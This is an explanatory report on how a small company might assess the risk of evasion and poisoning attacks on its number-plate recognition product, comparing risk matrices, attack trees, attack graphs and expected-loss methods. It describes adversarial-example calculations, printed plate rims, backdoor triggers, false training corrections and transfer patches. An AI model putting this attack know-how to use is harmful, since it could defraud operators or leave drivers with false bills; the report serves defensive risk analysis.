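# Assessing the risk of adversarial and poisoning attacks on a small company's computer-vision product

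## What is being assessed: the product, its attackers and the two kinds of attack

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from pictures and video. Companies sell it in products such as cameras that read number plates, count shoppers or pick out cracked parts on a production line. Most of these products rely on a machine-learning model, a program that learns from examples, called training data, rather than following rules written by a programmer. This exposes them to two kinds of attack that ordinary software does not face. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input to a trained model, digitally or in the physical scene, so that the model gives a wrong output. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the training images, their labels or the model file so that the resulting model misbehaves.

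In a security-risk assessment, a company estimates how much such attacks should worry it. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) uses the International Organization for Standardization's definition of risk as the consequence of an event combined with its likelihood. For an attack, likelihood is the estimated chance, or yearly rate, of a successful attempt. The consequence, or impact, is the harm that one success does to the company, its customers or other people.

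### The example company

This report uses an invented company as its example. The company has 25 staff and sells number-plate cameras to 120 private car parks. Each car park handles 400 stays a day, for a total of 48,000. The company's engineers downloaded a plate detector that somebody else had trained and fine-tuned it, which means they trained it further on their own pictures. Every month they retrain it on corrections that site operators make when they notice a misread plate. Plates that the software cannot read go to a human reviewer.

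### From the camera to the bill

A camera photographs a car as it drives in. Preprocessing software then crops, resizes and cleans the photograph before any model receives it. For example, the software in *BLPR* (2026), a design for a plate reader, straightens plates that tilt by more than ten degrees, removes visual noise from plates that face the camera almost squarely, and leaves those in between unchanged.

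The model comes next. A plate reader usually has two models, a detector that draws a box around the plate and a second model that reads the characters inside the box. *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates* (Kalidasu and Ganapathy, 2026) describes fast-alpr, an open-source reader of this kind. *PatrolVision* (2025) divides the work into four steps, which are finding the plate, separating its characters, recognising each one and reassembling the sequence. A model commonly gives a confidence score with its answer.

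Decision rules, which are ordinary code, then turn the answer into an action. In the example product, if the software reads a plate with high enough confidence, it pairs the car's arrival with its departure, works out the length of the stay and checks it against the payment, without human review. A plate that the software cannot read goes to the reviewer. Some firms have people check every charge. Parkingeye's *How is parking management regulated?*, a page from a car-park operator, describes a manual check in several steps before the firm issues a parking charge. The example company's reviewer sees only the plates that the software cannot read, so a plate that it misreads with high confidence never reaches the reviewer.

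The last stage, retraining, closes the loop. Operators' corrections become next month's training data, and the new model goes out to the sites.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) stress that the model is one component of the system that attackers face. An attack succeeds at the model level when the model's output on an image is wrong, and at the system level when the whole product, with its tracking, rules and human checks, does what the attacker wants. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction for self-driving cars, where a detector may miss a stop sign in some video frames and the car may still stop. Surveillance products have a similar structure. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026)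 point out that a tracker may gather evidence about a person over dozens of frames, so a single missed frame need not matter.

In the car park, suppose that a pattern beside the plate makes the model read an 8 as a B in one photograph. The attack has succeeded at the model level, but whether the driver parks for free depends on what the departure camera reads, how the rules treat an arrival with no matching departure, and whether a person looks at the picture. An intruder who adds a plate to the list of exempt vehicles also succeeds, even though the model reads the plate correctly.

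### Evasion

The textbook form of evasion is a small calculation. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of risks to machine-learning models and defences against them, write it as a search for the most damaging change to an input:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ \ell(f(x+\delta),\, y)$$

Here *x* is the original image, *y* the right answer and *f* the model. The loss ℓ grows as the model's output gets worse. The attacker looks for the change δ that makes the loss as large as possible while keeping the size of δ within a limit ε, often set so small that a person would not notice the change. The altered image *x* + δ is an adversarial example.

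In that pure form, the attacker edits pixels after the camera has taken the picture. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and similar machines, includes a version in which the attacker intercepts camera data before the operating system processes it. A driver cannot do this from the car, because somebody first has to break into the camera, its network or the server behind it.

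A physical attack needs no break-in, but it has other limits. The pattern has to work when printed, in changing light and from a range of distances and angles, and the attacker has to control the place where it is displayed. Kalidasu and Ganapathy put theirs on a printed rim around the plate, leaving the plate itself uncovered. They also distinguish two aims that a car-park company should keep separate. An attacker may want disruption, where the system fails to read the plate correctly, or impersonation, where it reads the plate as a specific other one that the attacker chose.

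Those aims have very different consequences for the example company. If an attack disrupts a read and the system returns "unread", the case goes to a person, who will probably read the plate. If an impersonation succeeds, the system accepts the wrong plate with high confidence and may bill a stranger. In a third case, the detector finds no plate, and the system may have no record that the car entered unless something else at the entrance counts vehicles.

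### Poisoning

Poisoning happens earlier, while the model is being built, and its effects appear later. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) classify it partly by effect in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Some poisoning degrades a model's overall performance, which ordinary accuracy checks will usually reveal. Targeted poisoning changes the output on a few chosen inputs, such as the plates of one delivery firm. A backdoor makes the model err only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears. For example, a poisoned plate reader might work normally except on cars with a small yellow square on the bumper, and read all of those as the same exempt plate. A test on ordinary photographs will not expose the fault, because they lack the trigger. The attacker needs access twice, however, first to plant the backdoor and later to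 show the trigger to a camera.

The example company's design allows tampering through both the downloaded detector and the monthly batch of corrections. An attacker could corrupt the detector without ever having heard of the company, because the same file goes to everyone who downloads it. A dishonest site operator, or someone using that operator's login, can attach false labels to genuine photographs in the monthly batch. Drivers have less power because they supply pictures by driving in, but someone else decides the label and whether the picture enters the batch. Researchers call an attack "clean-label" when the attacker doesn't control the label and has to do the damage through the image alone.

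Vassilev and colleagues connect the poisoning incidents they list to systems that kept updating on new data after release. Monthly retraining has the same weakness at a slower pace, but it gives the company a chance to test each new model before release.

| Stage | How evasion or poisoning enters | Other trouble at the same point |
|---|---|---|
| Image capture | Evasion: a printed rim around the plate | Glare, darkness, a covered lens |
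| Preprocessing | Evasion: altered pixels between camera and model | A bad crop or a faulty resize |
| Model | Poisoning: a corrupted download or a swapped model file | Ordinary misreading |
| Decision rules | No direct entry; the rules act on the model's wrong output | An intruder edits the exempt list |
| Human review | No direct entry; the reviewer catches the error or misses it | Haste, or a stolen reviewer login |
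| Retraining | Poisoning: false corrections or prepared images | Honest typing mistakes |

### What the attacker knows

Attackers differ in how much of the model they can examine. An attacker with white-box access can inspect the model itself. An engineer who leaves the company with a copy of the current model file has this access and can work out at home which printed pattern does the most damage. Anyone who attacks a firm that uses an unmodified open-source reader also has white-box access.

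An attacker with black-box access can at most send inputs and observe outputs. A driver who tries a different sticker on each visit and waits to see whether a bill arrives is running a very slow black-box attack. Such attacks work by trial and correction, and they go faster when the product returns a confidence score than when it returns only a final answer. A car park returns even less, perhaps a letter some days later or nothing at all. Apruzzese and colleagues call a system "invisible" when the people whose behaviour feeds it cannot readily tell what it did, when or why.

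An attacker who cannot inspect the target model can use a transfer attack, which he builds on a substitute model and then uses on the target. For example, a driver downloads a free plate reader, designs a rim that defeats it, and tries the rim at the company's car parks in the hope that both readers share the weakness.

The example company falls between these cases. It fine-tuned a public detector and kept the result private, so an attacker who guesses which detector it downloaded has a substitute closer to the company's model than most. Vassilev and colleagues call this kind of partial knowledge "gray-box", but Apruzzese and colleagues found papers using the same colour term for quite different amounts of knowledge. They recommend stating what the attacker knows about each component. A description such as "knows the original detector, does not know the fine-tuned weights or the confidence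 threshold" is longer than "gray-box", but an engineer can check it.

### Errors, tricks and break-ins

Most misread plates involve no attacker. *Zenbo Patrol* (2025), which describes a robot for spotting illegal parking, lists familiar causes: low light, strong reflections, motion blur, awkward angles and low resolution. More generally, Tan and colleagues note that accuracy on held-out test pictures predicts accuracy in use only if the two sets of conditions match, and they often do not. For example, a model tested on summer photographs may do badly in a wet November.

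Some tricks need no knowledge of machine learning. A bag over the lens, for example, would work just as well against a camera watched by a human guard. Tape over one digit is harder to classify. It alters the scene and produces a wrong output, so it fits the broad definition of evasion, but it is not an adversarial example in the technical sense because nobody calculated the change. This distinction has limited practical importance because real attackers tend to favour simple methods.

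Ordinary intrusion differs from both kinds of attack because it does not involve the model. Someone with a stolen password can delete a record, change a tariff or mark a bill as paid.

Vassilev and colleagues exclude ordinary inaccuracy and traditional cyberattacks from their taxonomy. That is reasonable for a taxonomy, but a company would be mistaken, for practical reasons, to exclude them from its risk assessment.

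The company will seldom know whether fog, tape or a printed rim caused an unpaid stay, because the loss looks the same. If ordinary causes spoiled only one stay in a hundred, that would already make 480 cases a day, and a handful of deliberate ones could go unnoticed for a long time. Attackers can also switch methods, so hardening the model against printed patterns achieves little if the same driver can bend the plate or a friend at the site can cancel the charge. An ordinary intrusion can become a poisoning attack. Someone who steals an operator login can enter false corrections, which reach the training data by the end of the month. The most useful protection against that attack may well be a second login step, which has nothing to do with machine learning.

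### Three questions

An assessment has to answer three questions: who would attack and how, how likely they are to succeed, and what one success costs.

A threat model is a statement of who might attack, what they want, what they know and what they can change. Apruzzese and colleagues use similar headings (goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy) and argue that each should cover the whole system. For the example company, one threat model might describe a regular commuter who wants to avoid paying, can download public plate readers, knows nothing about the company's own model, and can change only the car. Another would describe a site operator who wants to excuse friends from charges and can submit corrections. A third would describe a stranger who corrupts a popular detector and never learns that this company exists. The three threats need different defences, and the printed rim concerns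 only the commuter.

Likelihood depends on whether anyone tries an attack and whether it works. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest judging whether anyone will try by weighing the benefit to the attacker against the money, time and skill required. Saving a few parking fees would not justify a commuter spending a fortnight on a printed rim, but the effort could be worthwhile if the rim works for months or he can sell it to others. Kalidasu and Ganapathy designed their rim for a single vehicle, plate and reader, so a second driver might have to start again. To judge whether an attack would work, the company needs the chance that it succeeds against the whole system, but published success rates often describe the model alone.

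A risk assessment can easily overlook harm to people outside the company. Tan and colleagues observe that traditional software-risk work dealt mainly with harm to the organisation that develops the software and much less with harm to everyone else. In a car park, a disrupted read costs somebody a fee, while an impersonated plate leaves a stranger with a false bill, an appeal and some worry, and the company then gets the complaint. Scale also matters, because a printed rim affects one car at a time, whereas a poisoned model reaches all 120 car parks with the next monthly update.

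## Methods for combining likelihood and impact

To rank attacks, a company has to combine its estimates of how likely each attack is and how much harm it would do if it succeeded. The four main methods are to look up the two ratings in a table, break the attack into steps on an attack tree, trace it through a map of the company's computers called an attack graph, or multiply three numbers to get an expected yearly loss. The choice matters because published methods have ranked evasion and poisoning in opposite orders.

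### Ratings in a table

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote its version of the table method, often called a risk matrix, for government agencies, but any company may use it. In NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), the assessor first rates how likely somebody is to start the attack within a stated period, such as the next year, given the attacker's intent, capability and choice of targets. The assessor then rates how likely the attack is to do harm once it has started. Both ratings use five levels from Very Low to Very High, and a table combines them into an overall likelihood. For example, an attack with a Low likelihood of starting and a High likelihood of doing harm if it starts has a Moderate overall likelihood.

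Impact has the same five levels. They run from negligible effects (Very Low) through limited (Low), serious (Moderate) and severe or catastrophic effects (High) to several severe or catastrophic effects at once (Very High). A second table then gives the risk:

| Impact | Very Low likelihood | Low likelihood | Moderate likelihood | High likelihood | Very High likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
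| Very Low | Very Low | Very Low | Very Low | Very Low | Very Low |
| Low | Very Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Moderate | Very Low | Low | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| High | Low | Low | Moderate | High | High |
| Very High | Low | Moderate | High | Very High | Very High |

Suppose the car-park company considers the risk of a site operator submitting false corrections. It rates the likelihood of an attempt as Low, the likelihood that an attempt would do harm as High, and the impact as Moderate. The overall likelihood and the risk are then both Moderate. For a printed rim, it rates the likelihood of an attempt as Low, the likelihood of harm as Moderate, and the impact as Low, which makes both the overall likelihood and the risk Low. The method requires no arithmetic, and a manager can see which rating produced the result.

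The table works badly for a business that loses money in small amounts, because no risk can rate higher than its impact. In the Low-impact row, every likelihood from Low to Very High gives a rating of Low. For accidents, NIST describes Low likelihood as less than once a year but more than once every ten years, and Very High as more than 100 times a year. A low-impact accident therefore rates Low whether it happens once in five years or 200 times a year. As a partial remedy, NIST suggests that for risks with similar ratings, assessors note both the expected harm from one occurrence and the cumulative loss over the whole period.

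The scale rates deliberate attacks only with phrases such as "highly likely" and gives no frequencies. NIST notes in a footnote that the result is a score assessors assign from evidence, experience and judgment, not a statistical likelihood. Two assessors could both choose "somewhat likely" when one expects a single attempt a year and the other expects fifty.

### Steps on an attack tree

An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the top, the routes to that goal underneath, and the steps of each route below that. The analyst gives each step a chance of success and works upwards. Where the attacker must complete every step, the chances multiply, so two steps with chances of 0.5 and 0.2 give 0.1. Where any one of several routes is enough, the analyst works out the chance that all of them fail and subtracts it from one. Two independent routes with chances of 0.3 and 0.1 give:

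$$1-(1-0.3)(1-0.1)=1-0.7\times 0.9=0.37$$

Adding the two chances would give 0.40, which counts the 0.03 chance that both routes work twice.

Independence is a strong assumption, but it makes little difference here for alternative routes. The total falls to 0.3 if the weaker route works only when the stronger one does, and rises to 0.4 if the two never work together. The assumption matters more for steps that the attacker must complete in sequence. Two steps with a 0.3 chance each have a combined chance of 0.09 if they are independent, but 0.3 if the same skill or stolen password gets the attacker through both.

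The result also depends on how attackers behave. The figure of 0.37 applies to an attacker who tries both routes. An attacker who tries only the better route has a 0.3 chance of succeeding, and if half of attackers try only one route and half try only the other, the average chance is 0.2.

Yamaguchi (2023), in *Attack Tree Analysis for Adversarial Evasion Attacks*, used both of these alternative rules. The study built trees for three image classifiers, which recognised road signs, diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays and sorted pictures of clothing. It used 13 methods of making adversarial examples and 50 test images to measure how often each method fooled a classifier. Yamaguchi multiplied that error rate by a factor for ease of use, 0.9 for methods in a ready-made attack library and 0.7 for the rest, and kept only the best method in each scenario:

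$$P(\text{scenario})=\max_{m}\,(\text{error}_m\times\text{ease}_m)\times\prod_{s}p_s$$

Here *m* is a method and *p* is the chance of completing each ordinary step *s*, such as getting information about the model or sticking something on a road sign. The value at the top of the tree is a weighted average of the scenarios. One set of weights was 0.1 for white-box attacks, 0.3 for transfer attacks and 0.6 for attacks that send the model repeated queries.

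The attack probabilities were about 1 in 1,000 for the clothing classifier, 5 in 100,000 for road signs and 9 in a million for pneumonia. However, Yamaguchi assumed the probabilities of the ordinary steps, which ranged from 0.01 to 0.1. Multiplying two such probabilities can give anything from 0.0001 to 0.01, a hundredfold range, while the results for clothing and road signs differ only twentyfold. The ranking of the three systems may therefore reflect only these assumptions.

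Comparisons between protections on a single system are more reliable, because most of the assumed numbers stay the same. For the clothing classifier, blocking accounts that sent suspiciously many queries cut the attack probability by a factor of about 37. Adversarial training, which means training the model on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them, raised the probability by 50%. It stopped white-box attacks and most transfer attacks, but one query method worked better against the retrained model, and query attacks carried the most weight. With only 50 test images, chance may explain part of the increase. Still, a company that tested only white-box attacks would have missed the problem. Using both protections together cut the probability by a factor of about 80.

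Yamaguchi also used the trees to count the queries an attacker needs. The black-box attack that used the fewest queries against the road-sign classifier took 215. A commuter who learns one result per visit would need most of a working year to collect that many.

### Paths through an attack graph

An analyst builds a tree by hand, starting from a goal and breaking it down. An attack graph starts from a description of the company's computers, including which machines can reach each other, who can write to which files, and which programs have known flaws. Software then applies rules to work out what an attacker could reach. One rule might be that an attacker who can connect to a machine running a program with a certain flaw can run code on that machine. That conclusion may satisfy a condition of another rule, and a chain of such conclusions forms a path to the goal.

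*Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) extends MulVAL, an open-source attack-graph tool, to cover machine learning. Earlier tools treated a training file like any other file, so they missed that someone who alters it can change how a model on a different machine behaves.

Their inventory of a machine-learning system has 15 assets, from the stored data and the labelling process to the model file and performance monitoring. They separate attackers' access (11 kinds) from attackers' knowledge (nine kinds). One kind of access is being able to change what a sensor records, for example by altering an object in front of a camera. A driver with a printed rim needs no other access to carry out the attack. The attacker's goal can be tampering, denial of service (making the system unusable) or disclosure of information.

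Bitton and colleagues weighted the attributes by asking eight experts in machine-learning attacks and security to compare them two at a time. For example, the experts judged whether data similar to the training set is harder for an attacker to obtain than access to a sensor, and by how much on a nine-level scale. The researchers then turned the answers into weights using a standard procedure, the analytic hierarchy process. Any expert whose own answers contradicted each other too much had to revise them. Agreement among the eight experts reached 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers count anything above 0.6 as strong.

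The experts considered the deployed model file the hardest for an attacker to reach, and a sensor or similar data easy to access. They gave what the attacker needs more weight than the attack's impact or success rate. Evasion attacks that need only the model's final answers therefore ranked among the most severe. Poisoning attacks scored low despite their impact, because the attacker needs write access to the training data.

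For a whole path, the formula is Risk = Impact × Likelihood. The likelihood is found by multiplying the chances of the required steps, and alternative routes combine by the same rule that gave 0.37 above. Bitton and colleagues demonstrated this on an invented network with a public website, an online prediction service and a store of training data from which the model retrained every hour. For evasion, the attacker needs only the ability to send queries and an attack that works. For poisoning, the attacker must first exploit one flaw in the web server and another in the data store.

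| Path | Likelihood | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Poisoning | 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 = 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.10 |

Poisoning has twice the impact but half the risk, because it has more preconditions.

The method's equation 3, which converts an attack's performance into a probability, appears to contain a misprint. As printed, it assigns 0.35 to High performance, 0.61 to Medium and 0.71 to Low, so the best attacks are the least likely to work. The previous equation uses the same three numbers for the complexity of exploiting an ordinary flaw, where it makes sense for High to have the lowest probability. The demonstration uses 0.35 for a low-performing poisoning attack, so the intended order was probably the reverse of the printed one. With the equation as printed, poisoning would score 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.71 × 0.66 = 0.203, almost the same as the 0.201 for evasion.

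Even with the correction, the ranking holds only for that network. A site operator at the example company already has permission to submit training data, so they don't need to break into anything. Leaving the two ordinary flaws out of the calculation gives the poisoning path a score of 0.35 × 0.66 = 0.23, which is higher than the score for evasion.

The three likelihood values come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard for rating software flaws, not from observed success rates. Poisoning has an impact of 0.66 because it involves two kinds of violation, tampering and denial of service, while evasion involves one. This does not mean that poisoning costs twice as much. The formula also omits how often attacks are attempted, which is the first thing NIST asks an assessor to rate.

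### A score built from incident records

Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, ranked the two attacks the other way round. They sorted more than 1,200 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, into 29 groups of vulnerabilities. Each group has a likelihood score *L* from 0 to 5, which depends on how often such incidents appear in the database. It also has an impact score *I* from 1 to 5, which reflects the severity of harm, who is exposed to it and the legal consequences. A formula turns the two scores into a severity *U* between 0 and 1:

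$$U=1-e^{-k\,(L\times I)/25}$$

The constant *k* is 3 in the paper's examples. Severity makes up 35% of the final score, and the other 65% comes from five modifiers, which cover the sensitivity of the setting, regulation, technical exposure, public exposure and the risk left after protections.

For a general-purpose public tool such as a chatbot, training-data poisoning scores 0.756, in the High band, and adversarial inputs score 0.653, in the Moderate band. Bitton and colleagues rank evasion (adversarial inputs) first because it has fewer preconditions. Muhammad and colleagues rank poisoning first because they found more reports of it and gave it a higher impact score. Neither ranking measures the likelihood of an attack on a particular car-park camera.

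The formula also gives odd results at both ends of its range. Two groups with a likelihood of zero still score 0.438, because the modifiers contribute that much on their own. At the top, the curve flattens the most serious combinations, although Muhammad and colleagues say it amplifies them. Raising *L* × *I* from 0 to 5 adds 0.45 to the severity, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.04. A small company could use the five modifiers as a checklist, but it should not copy the scores into its risk register (its list of risks).

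### Expected yearly loss

The remaining method replaces scores with quantities that have units:

$$\text{expected yearly loss}=\text{attempts per year}\times\text{chance of success}\times\text{loss per success}$$

The first two terms match the first two ratings in the table method. The FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* explains this with the example of denial-of-service attacks on a website. The owner estimates how likely attacks are and how likely an attack is to take the site down. Together, these estimates give the frequency of downtime, and the owner evaluates the harm separately.

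Suppose a company faces 400 attempted attacks a year, each with a 0.25 chance of success and a loss of £20 if it succeeds. The expected loss is £2,000 a year. An attack attempted once in 50 years, with a 0.5 chance of success and a loss of £200,000, has the same expected yearly loss (0.02 × 0.5 × £200,000). The formula therefore includes the many small losses that a rating table can hide. However, a company with 25 staff can pay £2,000 a year out of its income, while a single loss of £200,000 might close it. The assessment should record the loss from one successful attack beside the expected yearly loss.

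For frequent attacks, a yearly rate is more useful than a probability. If successful attacks occur independently at a steady rate of λ a year, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−λ). This chance is 95% at three successful attacks a year and almost 100% at a hundred, so the probability barely changes while the losses grow more than thirtyfold. For an attack that succeeds once a century, the rate and the probability are practically the same.

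The chance of success in the formula must be the chance that an attack succeeds against the whole system, and an attack tree is a good way to estimate it. A poisoned model can keep causing losses until somebody notices, so the loss per successful poisoning attack is roughly the daily loss multiplied by the number of days before discovery.

### Harm to people outside the company

All four methods need a grade or a price for impact, whoever suffers the harm. NIST applies the five impact levels equally to individuals and to other organisations. Minor harm to a person is Low, significant harm that does not threaten life is Moderate, and death or a life-threatening injury is High. NIST lists harms to individuals such as identity theft, loss of personal information and damage to reputation, and harms to other organisations such as direct costs and damaged trust.

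Tan and colleagues suggest several factors that help with grading. One is what the system's output leads to, since an image classifier that helps to diagnose melanoma can do far more damage than one that identifies Lego bricks. Others are the number of people affected, whether they belong to groups with special legal protection, and whether they can avoid the system. For example, a patient may have to use a hospital's only car park, while a shopper can usually park elsewhere.

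A sensible procedure is to grade the harm to each group separately and use the highest grade. For an impersonated plate, the groups would be the company, the car park's owner and the driver who receives the false bill. Averaging the grades would understate the driver's loss because the company's is smaller.

The expected-loss formula can mislead if "loss" means only the company's costs, because a false bill that a stranger pays without complaint then counts as income. To avoid this, the company can separately estimate the number of people harmed per year, by multiplying successful attacks per year by people harmed per successful attack, and not convert the result to money.

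### Multiplying ranks

Many organisations number their likelihood and impact levels from 1 to 5 and multiply them. These numbers are ordinal, meaning they give the order of the levels but not the distance between them, so multiplying them can reverse a ranking. Suppose each level is ten times the one below, starting from once a century for likelihood and £10 for impact. An attack with likelihood 1 and impact 5 scores 5, and its expected loss is 0.01 × £100,000 = £1,000 a year. An attack with likelihood 2 and impact 3 scores 6, but its expected loss is only 0.1 × £1,000 = £100 a year. Organisations that use tenfold scales should add the levels instead, which gives these attacks scores of 6 and 5 and ranks them correctly.

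The tables in NIST's guide avoid the multiplication, but the wider criticism of risk matrices still applies to them. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. They can give very different risks the same rating, or rate the smaller of two risks higher. Cox also found that a matrix can do worse than random choice when frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe.

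*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains the argument with a two-by-two matrix of frequency and severity. The matrix rates a hazard as low risk if both values are low and as medium risk if only one is high. In the example, both quantities range from 0 to 1, with the line between low and high at 0.5, and frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity. A hazard with severity 0.3 and frequency 0.45 rates low, and its true risk is 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.135. A hazard with severity 0.1 and frequency 0.65 rates medium, but its true risk is only 0.065. Under these conditions, every medium-rated hazard is a smaller risk than every low-rated one.

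Parking losses may follow the same pattern, with frequent fee-dodging that costs little and rare model corruption that costs a lot. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Vatanpour and colleagues tested the criticism on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian data in which frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81). The low-risk category contained risks that differed a thousandfold. Yet the matrix put the real infections into low and medium in the right order, and the researchers found a reversal only after generating extra data points. They concluded that a matrix should inform a decision but not drive it.

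Other defenders value matrices mainly because they help people talk about risk. Julian Talbot (2018) finds them effective for getting timely results in a workshop and for presenting data, though he concedes that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. The Winton Centre's *The Risk Matrix*, a University of Cambridge leaflet, describes a redesigned matrix whose cells grow larger as the risk increases, a shape the UK government used in its 2020 National Risk Register. Members of the public who used the redesigned matrix to compare risks answered 11 of 18 questions correctly. This result is evidence of how well people read the matrix, but it doesn't show whether the ratings in it are right. A review of 30 papers in the petroleum-industry magazine JPT found that some flaws of matrices can be corrected while others are harder to remove.

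The levels in a likelihood-impact table can be vague. A small company can correct this with little effort by defining each level with a number, such as "one to ten successful attacks a year". It can then use the table to sort a long list of risks, and calculate the expected loss for the few that might change a spending decision.

### Probabilities from experts

A better formula for combining likelihood and impact can't correct inputs that have no evidence behind them. Yamaguchi assumed the probabilities of the ordinary steps, and Bitton and colleagues took theirs from a scoring standard. The eight experts in the Bitton study agreed strongly, but they may have formed their views from the same published experiments, and nobody compared their rankings with a record of real attacks.

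There is a good case for using expert judgment to rank the steps of an attack, but little support for using it to claim that an attack has a 0.35 chance of success. Experts may be more reliable on comparisons than on absolute chances. For example, it is easier to judge that a driver can alter a car more readily than a model file than to put a probability on either. The usual argument for recording such judgments is that the company has to decide anyway, and a written guess is better than an unstated one. NIST argues that assessors who state their method and give a reason for each value help other experts reproduce the result and help the company repeat the assessment later.

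### Ranges and single figures

When the inputs are this uncertain, a range is easier to defend than a single figure. For example, a company might expect 5 to 50 attempts a year, each with a 0.02 to 0.2 chance of success, and a loss of £50 to £200 per success. Multiplying these inputs gives an expected loss of £5 to £2,000 a year, but the three inputs are unlikely to all be at their lowest or all at their highest.

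A Monte Carlo simulation combines uncertain inputs by drawing a random value for each, multiplying the values, and repeating this thousands of times. If the company is 90% confident in the range for each input, and the inputs are independent and follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the 90% range for the yearly loss is about £17 to £590. The middle value is £100, but the average is about £180 because a few very bad years raise it.

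A range of risk scores can still mislead if the input ranges are too narrow. Muhammad and colleagues ran such a simulation for training-data poisoning and got a middle score of 0.756, with 90% of results below 0.771. The scores cluster because the simulation let likelihood and impact vary by only 10% either way, and few companies know the rate of poisoning attacks that precisely.

A spending decision often doesn't need an exact figure for the yearly loss. If the loss lies between £17 and £590, a protection that removes it for £10 a year is worth buying, and one that costs £2,000 is not, unless it also prevents harm to other people. The company needs better evidence only if the price falls inside the range. Single figures can still help managers rank risks and set budgets, because overlapping ranges may not show which risk comes first. Another argument for single figures is that NIST counts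 cost, timeliness and ease of use among the things that matter in an assessment.

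## Laboratory experiments: what evasion and poisoning need to succeed

The expected-loss formula requires the chance that an attack succeeds. Most published figures for this chance come from laboratory experiments, and they range from 0 to 100%. Much of the difference comes from how much the researchers let the attacker know and change, so a company should use a published rate only if its own attackers could know and change about as much.

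### Calculating an adversarial example

An attacker with white-box access can calculate how the loss would change if any one pixel became slightly brighter. These slopes, one for each pixel, make up the gradient. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, describe a widely used attack, projected gradient descent, that follows the gradient in small steps:

$$x^{(t+1)}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left(x^{(t)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x\,\ell(f(x^{(t)}),y)\right)\right)$$

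At each step *t*, the attack makes every pixel brighter or darker by the same small amount α, whichever raises the loss. The clip operation then pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its value in the original image *x*.

The change to each pixel can be tiny because the effects add up. Suppose a model's score were a weighted sum of the brightness of 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of +0.001 or −0.001. Changing one pixel by 8 levels, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, would move the score by 0.008. Changing every pixel by 8 levels, each in the harmful direction, would move it by 80. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.8. Real models are more complicated, but they often respond to small changes enough like a weighted sum for the calculation to work.

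An attacker who fully knows the model and controls the pixels can succeed every time. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) tested simulated decals on vehicles in 24 computer-generated aerial pictures. All 24 attacks worked when each picture had a decal calculated for it. A single decal that had to serve every vehicle, height and position worked in 58% of the same pictures, and in 42% when restricted to a printable design. A driver needs the single decal, because the same sticker has to work every time they park.

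Impersonation uses the same calculation, except that the attacker aims for a specific wrong answer. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 150 papers, describes this as harder than causing an arbitrary error. It should be harder still for a number plate, because a single wrong character makes the impersonation fail.

### Learning from the system's answers

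An attacker without the model file can estimate the model's gradient by querying it. In a score-based attack, they change the picture slightly, submit it and note whether the confidence score rises or falls. After enough queries, they have a rough gradient or enough examples to train a substitute model. A decision-based attack uses only the final answer, which reveals less per query because most small changes to the picture don't change it.

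Reported query counts vary widely. Yamaguchi's black-box attacks on a road-sign classifier took as few as 215 queries. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) includes a table of earlier methods, which lists a 2023 patch against object detectors that took up to 110,000 queries and had no physical test. One likely reason for the difference is that a patch meant to work in many pictures has to be tested on many pictures.

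The risk to the car-park company depends mainly on how an attacker could send the queries. A driver who learns one result a day would need about 300 years to make 110,000 queries. If the company put a free demo of its reader online, with confidence scores, a program could send that many in a day, at just over one a second. Eykholt and colleagues argue that such probing looks very different from ordinary use. They found that simple detection methods could stop existing attacks before they started, but caution that these methods may not suit every application.

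### Attacks built on a substitute model

A transfer attack needs no queries, but its success depends on how closely the substitute resembles the target. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) designed patches to fool one object detector, YOLOv2, pasted them onto photographs of people, and ran other detectors on the patched photographs. They measured average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses people or reports people who are not there. The table compares one of their best patches with a patch of random pixels.

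| Detector | Score with random patch | Score with calculated patch |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, used to calculate the patch | 92 | 16 |
| YOLOv5n, a small later version | 92 | 34 |
| DETR, a different design | 78 | 51 |
| Faster R-CNN, a different design | 95 | 71 |
| YOLOv5x, a large later version | 88 | 78 |

The calculated patch lowered the known detector's score by 76 points more than random pixels did, but YOLOv5x's by only about ten. A family name shared by two detectors is therefore a poor guide to whether an attack will transfer between them. These tests were digital. Bagley and colleagues also tried the transfer attacks physically, but write that the results "were not good enough to be reported". If other researchers leave out their failures too, the published success rates will be too high.

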